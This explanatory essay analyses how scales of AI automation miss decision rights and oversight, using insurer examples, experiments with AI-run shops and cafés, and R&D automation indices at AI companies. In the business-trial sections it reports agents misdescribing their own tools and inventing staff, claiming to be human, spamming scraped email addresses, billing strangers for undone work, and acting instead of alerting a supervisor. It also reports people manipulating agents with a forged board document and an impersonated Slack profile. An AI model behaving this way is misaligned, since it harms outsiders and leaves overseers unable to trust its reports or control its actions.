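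The order of the tasks also matters. If people do the second and fourth of five steps and a computer does the others, the work changes hands four times. If people do the last two steps, it changes hands once. The share of automated steps is 60 per cent either way, but each handover takes time and may require someone to explain or check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of such steps, in which AI can carry out unbroken chains. Their data support the model. AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring steps, and jobs whose AI-suitable steps lie far apart use less AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) accordingly warns that a score which treats tasks as independent will be wrong about which jobs are at risk.

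One alternative to averaging is to let a single factor act as a veto. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an index that rates the technology for a work activity from 0 to 3 and the business risk from 1 to 5. If the risk is high enough, the activity counts as unsuitable for automation however good the technology is. But the index still rates a whole occupation by weighting and combining its activities. A single factor can also stop a whole organisation's work. If the only person who decides claims in the first unit falls ill, the unit pays no claims, even though its average level is still 8.2.

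### Five people and 10,000 claims

The levels do not measure how much work each person has to do, so no method of combining them can show it. Suppose an insurer's computer proposes decisions on 10,000 claims a day and a person has to approve each one. Every decision is then at level 5. If a proper review takes two minutes, a day's reviews take 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours. That is work for about 42 people on eight-hour days without breaks.

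If the insurer employs five people instead, they have 14.4 seconds for each claim, which may not be long enough to open the file. The level is still 5, because the computer cannot pay until somebody presses the button. The insurer could cut its reviewers from 42 to five, and lose most of the scrutiny, without changing any rating.

Hurried approval can still be useful. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 proposals are wrong, and five people can properly review 1,200 of them in a day, or 12 per cent. If they picked these at random and spotted every error in them, they would catch about 12. Glancing at all 10,000 would catch more if a glance revealed more than 12 per cent of the errors. The rating would be 5 whether they caught 80 errors or none.

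The insurer might do better still by choosing the 1,200 claims that look most expensive or doubtful for human review and letting the computer pay the rest. The other 8,800 would then be at level 7 or above. This would raise the average level of automation and, quite possibly, improve human oversight.

### Who has the right to decide, and who decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) showed why it can be sensible for an overloaded reviewer to approve everything. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often have little control over it.

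In their model, a subordinate recommends a project and a superior can overrule the recommendation. Each of them learns either what every possible project would yield or nothing at all, with a probability that depends on effort. A superior who knows the yields picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the recommendation, because some projects are disastrous and she might pick one by mistake. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is.

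Suppose a subordinate is informed 90 per cent of the time. If the superior has time to look into 80 per cent of decisions, the subordinate controls 18 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.9). If the superior can look into only 10 per cent, the subordinate controls 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), even though the superior's right to overrule is the same. Levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale describe this right, so they measure formal authority, and the insurer's five reviewers may have little real authority.

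Aghion and Tirole thought that some overload was good for an organisation, because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. An insurer may not gain this benefit from software, which presumably examines a claim just as thoroughly whether or not anyone overrules it. The insurer still loses control, and how much that matters depends on how closely the software's recommendations match what the insurer would have wanted. Reviewers with 14.4 seconds per claim will struggle to judge this.

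Levels also do not show which decisions the same person or system controls. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided every decision in an organisation into four steps.

| Step | In the insurance unit | On the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Proposing to pay a claim | Getting and selecting options |
| Ratification | Approving the payment | Approval at level 5, veto at level 6 |
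| Implementation | Sending the money | Starting the action |
| Monitoring | Judging how well those responsible have decided, and rewarding them accordingly | Missing; reports at levels 7 to 9 only supply information for it |

The first and third steps usually go together, and Fama and Jensen called them decision management. They called ratification and monitoring decision control. They hypothesised that when the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, surviving organisations give control of those decisions to somebody else. One person may manage some decisions and control others, but should not have exclusive charge of both for the same decision. At the top of a large company, a board of directors approves the managers' main plans and can dismiss the managers.

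Accountants apply the idea to small matters too. They recommend that an employee who sends out bills should not also receive or record customers' payments, since that employee could pocket a payment and cancel the bill. If a company automates both jobs at level 8, each job is rated 8 whether the company uses two independent systems or one AI agent. With one agent, however, an error in a bill could reappear in the record of payments, and nobody would see a mismatch.

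An AI agent bears none of the financial consequences of its decisions, so the argument for separate control applies fully to it, but some of the means of control don't work on it. The board that Fama and Jensen described sets managers' pay, and its outside members are careful because they have reputations to protect. A company can replace an AI agent but cannot cut its pay. Using a second AI agent as the controller may not help much if both run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The theory is also limited because Fama and Jensen inferred it from the kinds of organisation that survive, and they accepted that small firms whose owners make the decisions can do without the separation.

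Third, a level does not specify what happens to the cases a worker or machine cannot handle. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, theorised that hierarchies exist because finding out who knows the answer to a problem takes effort. In this theory, production workers therefore learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, reported that early empirical studies confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though these studies predate AI agents.

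An insurer that automates ordinary claims at level 7 has to decide which claims are not ordinary. If it receives 10,000 claims a day and the computer passes 3 per cent to specialists, they handle 300 a day. A more cautious setting might pass on 12 per cent, or 1,200. The insurer would then need four times as many specialists, although ordinary claims would still be automated at level 7. If specialists used to learn by handling the easy claims that the computer now takes, the insurer may also struggle to train new ones, which is Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators.

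An organisation can change even when the automation level of every task stays the same, so a list of those levels would not show the change. When one employee hands a case to another, some of what the first one knew about it gets lost. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, uses a model to show that AI can lead companies to divide work into different jobs just by reducing this loss, without automating any of the work. For example, an insurer with a good tool for summarising case files might split one adjuster's job between two people.

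### Agents that report to other agents

Each of the ten levels describes one person and one computer, so it is clear who informs whom, but this may be unclear in a company that uses many AI agents.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, describes factory systems in which agents direct other agents. A manager agent turns a user's typed request into a sequence of things the machines can do, and operator agents turn each step into commands for transport robots and robot arms. In a test with 50 requests, 88 per cent of the planned sequences ran successfully and did what the user had asked.

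The system can also assign work to people, requesting a step through a screen much as it would request a movement from a robot. Xia therefore applies the electrotechnical ratio separately to planning the process and to carrying it out. A system might plan everything automatically while people do half the steps. On the ten-level scale, by contrast, the computer advises a person, acts for them or ignores them, but never gives them instructions.

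One of the test cases shows why it matters who receives a report. A conveyor had failed to move forward, and the agent should have alerted a supervisor. Instead, it tried running the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. If an operator agent did this in a real factory, it might then report the action to its manager agent. At level 7 the computer "informs the human", but this report would go to another computer. The human supervisor might learn about the failure from a summary, or not at all.

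Approval is just as ambiguous. Suppose one agent at an insurer proposes to pay a claim, a second checks the proposal, and a third sends the money once the second approves. The third agent behaves as a computer does at level 5, but no person has approved the payment, so for the insurer's staff it is at level 7 or above. The insurer could still truthfully tell customers that every payment needs approval.

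Even when a report reaches people, "informs" can cover very different arrangements. A computer that sends a team of five a message about each of 10,000 payments a day fits level 7, and each person receives 2,000 messages. A computer that reports only the 50 strangest payments is at level 9, because it chooses what to report, yet the team would probably know more about what was going wrong. A useful description would specify who receives the report, how soon, and what they can still do about it.

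The customer does not appear on the scale either. A person whose claim the insurer refuses may want an explanation or an appeal, but the decision's level of automation is the same whether or not the insurer offers them.

### Goals, accountability and the cost of replacing a person

The levels apply only after someone has decided what the work is for. Suppose an insurer sets up its system to pay valid claims quickly, and a year later changes the goal to paying out as little as the law allows. Refusals would rise, perhaps steeply, even if every task stayed at the same level of automation.

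The scale also leaves out responsibility for the result. At level 5, a person approves each payment, but a reviewer with 14.4 seconds per payment can hardly be blamed for missing an error that takes two minutes to find. The manager who decided to employ five reviewers instead of 42 had more influence over the number of errors, and that decision is not one of the rated tasks.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, deal with accountability by putting a price on it. In their model, a company gives a task to whichever person or AI system can do it at the lowest cost, including a charge for risk. AI replaces a person if

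*C*(AI) + *λR*(AI) < *C*(person) + *λR*(person),

where *C* is the ordinary cost, *R* is the risk and *λ* measures how much the company minds risk. A person's risk includes errors, absence and resignation. The risk of an AI system is a weighted sum of three parts: that it is unreliable, that it breaks regulations, and that it damages the company's reputation. Nobody can punish an AI system or hold it legally liable. Banerjee and Singh argue that giving it a job with a lot of responsibility therefore raises all three parts, and may make a person the cheaper choice even at a much higher salary.

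They make three assumptions about costs:

- Making an AI system more capable raises its cost no faster than additional skill raises a person's pay.
- The cost of training the system becomes negligible for each use as the company uses it in more places.
- The cost of coordination rises no faster from one rank to the next for AI than for people.

The replacement condition follows directly from choosing the cheaper option and does not depend on these assumptions. The assumptions do make AI more likely to be the cheaper option, especially for skilled or senior work.

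In a worked example, Banerjee and Singh apply the model to a professional services firm with 341 staff, in which every manager supervises four people. An analyst costs $94,000 a year plus a risk charge of $7,500. An AI system costs about $11,000 plus a risk charge of $30,000, so replacing an analyst saves about $60,600. To estimate which ranks are most likely to lose their jobs to AI, they multiply the saving at each rank by a number for how feasible replacement is.

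| Rank | People | Saving per position, after risk | Assumed feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | $173,700 | 0.25 | 43.4 |
| Senior managers | 4 | $131,600 | 0.55 | 72.4 |
| Managers | 16 | $103,900 | 1.00 | 103.9 |
| Junior managers | 64 | $82,300 | 0.80 | 65.8 |
| Analysts | 256 | $60,600 | 0.50 | 30.3 |

Middle managers rank as the most vulnerable only because of the feasibility column, whose numbers Banerjee and Singh chose to illustrate this possibility. Without that column, the chief executive would be the best person to replace. Similarly, the analyst would be cheaper than the AI system if the system's risk charge were a little over three times as high. Even a company that can estimate salaries to the nearest thousand dollars may not know whether its risk charge is right to within a factor of three.

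The model also predicts flatter companies with fewer layers of management. This prediction, too, depends largely on an assumption, namely that once AI makes senior coordination cheaper, the company can remove a layer without raising its costs. Banerjee and Singh mention a rival model, by Xu and colleagues, in which the number of people each manager supervises need not rise steadily as AI improves.

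For a whole organisation, they find that complete automation is cheapest if AI is at least as cheap as a person for every task. They reach this result by adding up single tasks, and they acknowledge that it holds only if the tasks are separable. The arguments about bottlenecks and chains are reasons to doubt that the tasks are separable. An AI system might be cheaper than a person at each of five steps when people do the other four, but the company might still want a person somewhere in the sequence to notice when the steps do not fit together.

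Putting a price on accountability allows a company to compare it with a salary, which the levels do not allow. But a price does not determine who has to explain a wrong refusal to the customer. The model also counts harm to customers only to the extent that it costs the company money, for instance through fines or lost business.

### Task levels beside a map of decision rights

Tasks are still worth rating despite these problems, because labels for larger units can be worse. In 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of which jobs computers could take over, starting from 70 jobs that they had classed by hand as fully automatable or not. Such labels ignore the variety of work within a job. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn accounted for this variety by analysing tasks, estimates of the share of jobs at high risk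 fell to between 9 and 14 per cent across OECD countries. A single level for a whole company would ignore even more variety.

A task level also specifies something definite, such as whether a payment can go out before a person agrees to it. An auditor can check this in the system's settings and notice if somebody changes it. Anyone applying Fama and Jensen's four steps needs this information too, since they can't say who ratifies a payment without knowing whether anyone has to.

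It makes sense to keep the levels as one column in a larger table that also shows decision rights (who has the recognised authority to make each decision). The table below sketches this for the imaginary insurer after it decides that its five handlers will review only the 1,200 most doubtful claims.

| Decision | Level | Who proposes it and carries it out | Who approves it | Who checks it afterwards | Load |
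|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rules for paying claims | 1 | Head of claims | Board committee | Internal auditors | A few changes a year |
| Sort claims into routine and doubtful | 8 | AI system | Nobody, claim by claim | Auditors, from a sample of routine claims | 10,000 a day |
| Pay a routine claim | 8 | AI system | Nobody, claim by claim | Auditors, from the same sample | 8,800 a day |
| Pay or refuse a doubtful claim | 5 | AI system | Five claims handlers | Head of claims | 1,200 a day, two minutes each |
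| Decide a customer's appeal | 1 | Appeals handler | Head of claims, for large sums | Auditors | 40 a day, 12 minutes each |

Sorting claims deserves the most attention, although it might not have appeared on a list of tasks. The AI system determines which claims a person sees, so if it wrongly sorts a claim as routine, the five handlers cannot correct the mistake. Only the auditors' sample or a customer's complaint would reveal it. The auditors should therefore report to the board and not to the head of claims, who wrote the rules that the system applies.

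The insurer also has to name someone accountable for each row. The head of claims could answer for the sorting, and the board committee for the number of handlers. The handlers would answer only for errors that a careful person could find in two minutes.

Most of the table describes formal authority. To estimate real authority, the insurer could count how often the handlers change what the AI system proposes. A low count is ambiguous, because the handlers may be careless or the proposals may be good. A better method is to include some proposals with known errors. If the handlers catch nine out of ten, they have real authority, but if they catch only one, the AI system is in effect making the decision and the rating of 5 is misleading.

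Such a table takes far more work than a list of levels, and it goes out of date whenever the insurer changes its staff or software. A large company could probably maintain one only for decisions that involve a lot of money or could seriously harm somebody. The table also doesn't produce a single number for ranking companies, but two insurers could compare particular rows, such as how long a person spends on a refusal before the customer receives it.

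## Businesses run by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a few companies began letting AI agents run small businesses to see how well they would do. The agents did most of the day-to-day work of buying, pricing and answering customers, while people did the physical work and kept some of the decisions. The businesses are small enough to examine one decision at a time, so they allow a rough test of whether levels of automation or decision rights better explain how an organisation performs.

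### One agent in charge of a shop

The best-documented case is a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes roughly the first month. Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, and put Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

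Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused to sell harmful goods, but it was bad at making money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. When somebody questioned this, it announced the end of discount codes, but it brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. For a day or so it claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

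The shop lost money. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to missing tools and to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

Agents in other offices had the same weakness. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines, which had sold more than $14,000 of goods. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened, and the agents would presumably have done worse without this help. In one promotion, an agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It cancelled the orders only after somebody asked whether the business could afford them and it asked Andon Labs for advice.

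### A manager, some tools and a checklist

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the shop. They moved Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), gave it better tools and made it follow procedures. They also added Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash, a chief executive agent whose job was to set targets and approve financial decisions. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

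The chief executive, Seymour Cash, seems to have contributed little to this. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of a sale. Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes sent each other messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive.

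The agents followed the chain of command. Andon Labs also described a deployment where a chief executive directed two operations agents. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw the operations agents try to overrule or sidestep a decision. At Anthropic, the trouble was that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. For example, an employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

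The procedures and tools were more useful. Claudius now had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting for it. It could also see what it had paid for each item in the inventory system and collect payment from customers before ordering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic ranked the procedures among the changes that helped most. Clothius also helped, partly because its job was clearly separate and let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

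In the four-type model's terms, the tools and procedures improved the information Claudius had before it decided, and the chief executive added an approval afterwards. The approval was of little use because the chief executive, also an AI agent, had no knowledge that Claudius lacked.

This comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic kept changing the system during the trial. Much of the improvement may be due to the newer models, or to the customers, who had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. A fair test of the chief executive would compare similar shops over the same weeks, some with a chief executive and some without.

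Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One of their tricks was to forge a document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's power to approve anything, and Seymour Cash accepted it.

### Levels and decision rights in the same shop

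The table lists decision rights in the second phase of Anthropic's shop alongside levels from the ten-level scale. The levels are judgments about how the agents shared each decision with people.

| Decision | Level | Who had the right to decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a price | 7 or 8 | Claudius | Far fewer sales at a loss than in the first phase |
| Treat a customer leniently | 7 or 8 | Seymour Cash, at Claudius's request | About eight requests in nine succeeded |
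| Pay a supplier | 5 | A person, at an agent's request | People could stop a bad purchase |
| Restock the shelves | None fits | Claudius asked, and people did the work | The shelves stayed stocked |
| Appoint the chief executive | 1 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claudius announced that an employee had won the job, and the project's overseers reversed this |

Requests for lenient treatment went to an agent, Seymour Cash, which approved most of them. Payments to suppliers needed a person's approval, which was a much better safeguard. At one of Andon Labs' machines, someone copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the machine's agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a human still had to make the final purchase.

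Decision rights therefore better explain which mistakes cost the shop money. They don't explain why Claudius made fewer pricing mistakes in the second phase, because it had the right to set prices in both phases, at about the same level of automation. Its information, procedures and underlying model did change, but neither column records these.

The column of rights also leaves out the customers' influence. Customers had no right to set prices, but in the first phase they often got the price they wanted by asking for it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Claudius had formal authority, but its customers had much of the real authority.

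### A store and a café with human staff

Simulations had made agents look increasingly ready to run larger businesses. In TheAgentCompany, a mock software firm released in 2024, the best agent then available completed only about a quarter of the tasks alone. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' own simulation, a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Every model struggled with it in late 2024, but Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline in May 2025, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French account of a company announcement. By the end of 2025, the best models were also running real vending machines at a profit.

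In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent named Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

The store has lost money, though reports disagree about how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, put the loss at $62,000 after about four months. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, which implies a loss of $40,000. The two figures may include different costs. Rent alone was $37,500 over five months, so even a competent manager might have struggled to make a profit so soon.

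Luna was a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the store. In August the press reported that it had dismissed an employee, but according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to find its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

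Luna's suggestion is level 4 on the ten-level scale, and came only after people had prompted Luna. Luna then quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). Andon Labs, not Luna, was the staff's legal employer and guaranteed their pay.

It is harder to establish who makes the store's ordinary decisions. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp them. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" about broken tools and uncertain strategy. An agent's description of its own work is poor evidence. When Andon Labs' staff asked earlier agents how they worked, one described a purchasing tool it did not have, and another invented a pricing team with four named members.

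Felix Carson, a clerk at the store, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. According to Slashdot, he sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Another employee told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. A list of tasks would put Luna in charge of the staff, but the staff were quietly correcting for its gaps, and the levels of automation don't account for that work.

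Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble with memory. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet access and a permit for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and, on some days, bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. In about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona forgot old orders when they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at once. If so, a stock list that it had to check before ordering might have helped more than a manager, as at Anthropic's shop.

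### Businesses without human help

Other trials removed most of the people. Bottleneck Labs, a company that studies such agents, first gave the model GPT 5.6 Sol a working phone app, some money and 24 hours. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent improved the app but brought in no revenue, and that the number of users rose only from 61 to 66.

Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had earned anything, according to the company's report, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Purchases had cost about $360 and running the models about $2,800. Most of the agents were idle most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and sent them spam. The agent running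 on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs had to void the invoices.

Agents running Andon Labs' vending machines had made similarly poor judgments, but these affected outsiders less because a human decided whether messages were sent. One agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, which a vending business had no use for, and a human reviewer stopped it. The wording of the goal may also have mattered, since an instruction to make as much money as possible does not limit how the agent does so.

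Andon Labs set such limits in its latest trial, which began on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It spent $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing.

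These results matter because they come from current models. Claudius began on a model that Anthropic has replaced several times, and Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, so their mistakes may be a poor guide to what a newer agent would do in the same shop. But 77 hours is a short time to build a business, and few human founders would make a profit in it either. Ranking the agents by profit over so short a period also favours cautious ones, since an agent that kept its $1,000 and did nothing would have finished ahead of all three models.

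Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2026 it opened Pion, the platform on which the 15 businesses ran, to outside users who want agents to run their companies. It has published many embarrassing failures, so there is no sign that it hides bad results. But it chooses which businesses to try, when its staff step in and which incidents to describe. Such a small, selected sample cannot show how often agents would fail in ordinary companies.

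## Measuring automation inside AI companies, 2026

One person can follow most of the decisions of an agent that runs a shop, but a large AI company makes far too many for that. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were handing much of their research and development (R&D) to AI agents. Outsiders wanted to know how much, because AI that helps to build its successors could speed up progress and make it harder for people to follow. The companies and outside researchers tried several measures, including another scale from 0 to 5.

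### A list of research tasks

Forecasters had usually relied on easily measured quantities, such as computing power or the length of the programming tasks that AI could finish. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, started from the work AI researchers do. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations, which economists use to study automation one task at a time. Its descriptions are too broad for studying AI research. One task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an AI researcher does.

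Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore listed more than sixty narrower tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, includes watching training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping finished models available to users. They split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They went into particular detail on tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do these.

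They then rated how far current AI automated each task, from AL0 to AL5. To compare their rubric with the ten-level scale, suppose the error in a training run suddenly jumps and somebody has to decide whether to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. The last two columns are illustrations.

| Level | The AI's part in the task | Watching over the training run | The decision to go back, on the ten-level scale |
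|---|---|---|---|
| AL0. Not used | Adds nothing | An engineer watches the graphs | 1 |
| AL1. Marginal | Is occasionally convenient | The engineer asks a chatbot what such a jump can mean | 1 |
| AL2. Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | The AI summarises the logs, and the engineer looks for the cause | 1 |
| AL3. Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | The AI finds a likely cause and suggests going back, and the engineer decides | 4 |
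| AL4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, the AI prepares the restart and the engineer approves it | 5 |
| AL5. Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The AI restarts the run itself | 7 to 10 |

The two scales draw fine distinctions at different levels of automation. From AL0 to AL2, the engineer decides alone, and the levels differ in how much useful work the AI does. AL5 combines four levels that Sheridan and Verplank kept separate, so the rating is the same whether the engineer hears about every restart or none.

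Epoch AI's rubric also partly reflects how good the AI is, which the ten-level scale does not. For example, an engineer who consults a chatbot every day but gets no useful help from it is still at AL0. A task's rating can therefore rise because the AI has improved or because people have stopped checking its work, and the rating does not show which.

Denain, Kwon and Ho called their ratings quite subjective. They also warned that a list based on how people work today might miss what matters later. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, for example, and may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.

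### Anthropic's index

Epoch AI had rated what AI could generally do, not how any one company worked. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applied the same rubric to Anthropic's own research. The result, a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, takes five steps:

1. Choose a sample of employees.
2. Extract the tasks they worked on from internal records, such as Slack messages and documents.
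3. Freeze this "basket" of tasks, so that ratings for different months cover the same work.
4. Have Claude rate each task from AL0 to AL5.
5. Compare Claude's ratings with ratings by employees.

In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work (AL4), up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two-thirds was at AL3, where the AI does large pieces and people still make the decisions and put the pieces together.

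The word "leads" is easy to misread because, at AL4, a person still makes the request, can correct the AI along the way and approves what it produces. Ghaffary, for example, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described more than a quarter of the work as driven by Claude.

The finding that no work was autonomous also depends on how AL5 is defined. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's AL5 requires an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Epoch AI's AL5 allows a little human involvement and does not require the AI to find the problem. An agent that fixed every fault an engineer pointed out and deployed the fixes without approval might meet Epoch AI's definition but not Anthropic's.

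Freezing the basket makes the index resemble a consumer price index, which follows the cost of the same goods from month to month. If the tasks changed as well as the ratings, the share could rise just because staff had moved to work that AI does well. But a frozen basket leaves out new work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees were turning to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents were doing. Suppose AI leads 26 of the basket's 100 equal tasks. If staff have since added 20 meta-work tasks of the same size, all led by people, AI leads 26 tasks out of 120, or 22 per cent of what the company now does.

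### How far the raters agreed

Claude and an employee gave a task the same level 59 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 per cent of the time. Two employees who rated the same task gave it the same level only 35 per cent of the time.

Raters are more likely to agree by chance when most tasks are at the same level. Suppose that 26 per cent of tasks were at AL4, 65 per cent at AL3 and 9 per cent at AL2, which fits the August results. Two raters who assigned levels at random in these proportions would agree exactly on 50 per cent of tasks (0.26² + 0.65² + 0.09²). They would be within one level of each other on 95 per cent, because they would differ by two levels only when one chose AL2 and the other AL4.

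On this assumption, 59 per cent is modestly better than chance and 97 per cent is barely better. The 35 per cent is worse than chance, so the employees can't all have assigned levels in those proportions. They must have used a wider range of levels than the index shows, or some must have rated consistently higher than others. The check may also have used a different mix of tasks from the August index, which would change the benchmark.

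Claude agreed with employees more often than they agreed with each other, possibly because it usually chose a level near the middle of their opinions. That would make it a consistent rater, but would not show that it was right about any particular task. Employees may also have known things about their work that never appeared in Slack.

An error of one level matters a great deal at the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because it changes whether a task counts towards the 26 per cent. If AI really led 20 per cent of the tasks and collaborated on 71 per cent, and the rater put one in ten of each group on the wrong side of the boundary, the index would show 25 per cent.

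If the rater applied the rubric the same way to both months, such errors do not easily explain the rise since February, so the trend is better evidence than the level. Even so, Claude did not necessarily do 26 times as much work in August as in February. Many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February, and a moderate improvement could have raised them all to that level.

### What OpenAI measured

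In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents' total running time far exceeded the hours its staff worked, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. In November, OpenAI reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

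Agents supplied 85 per cent of the workdays in OpenAI's count, but they did not necessarily do 85 per cent of the research. An agent may spend a day on an approach that it throws away, or on something that nobody would have paid a person to do. In one project, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours for one result, as many hours as 440 people work in a year. Pistillo and colleagues, citing OpenAI, consider the relationship between such counts and research progress uncertain.

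OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of tasks in November, but it reported agents' success rates for each category of task and gave no automation levels. A task where agents succeed 95 per cent of the time but a researcher still checks every result would have a lower automation level than one where they succeed 60 per cent of the time and nobody checks.

The same month, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed a measure based on perplexity, which does not take the division of work into account. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next token was on average equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the figure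 for the newest models is about 2.2.

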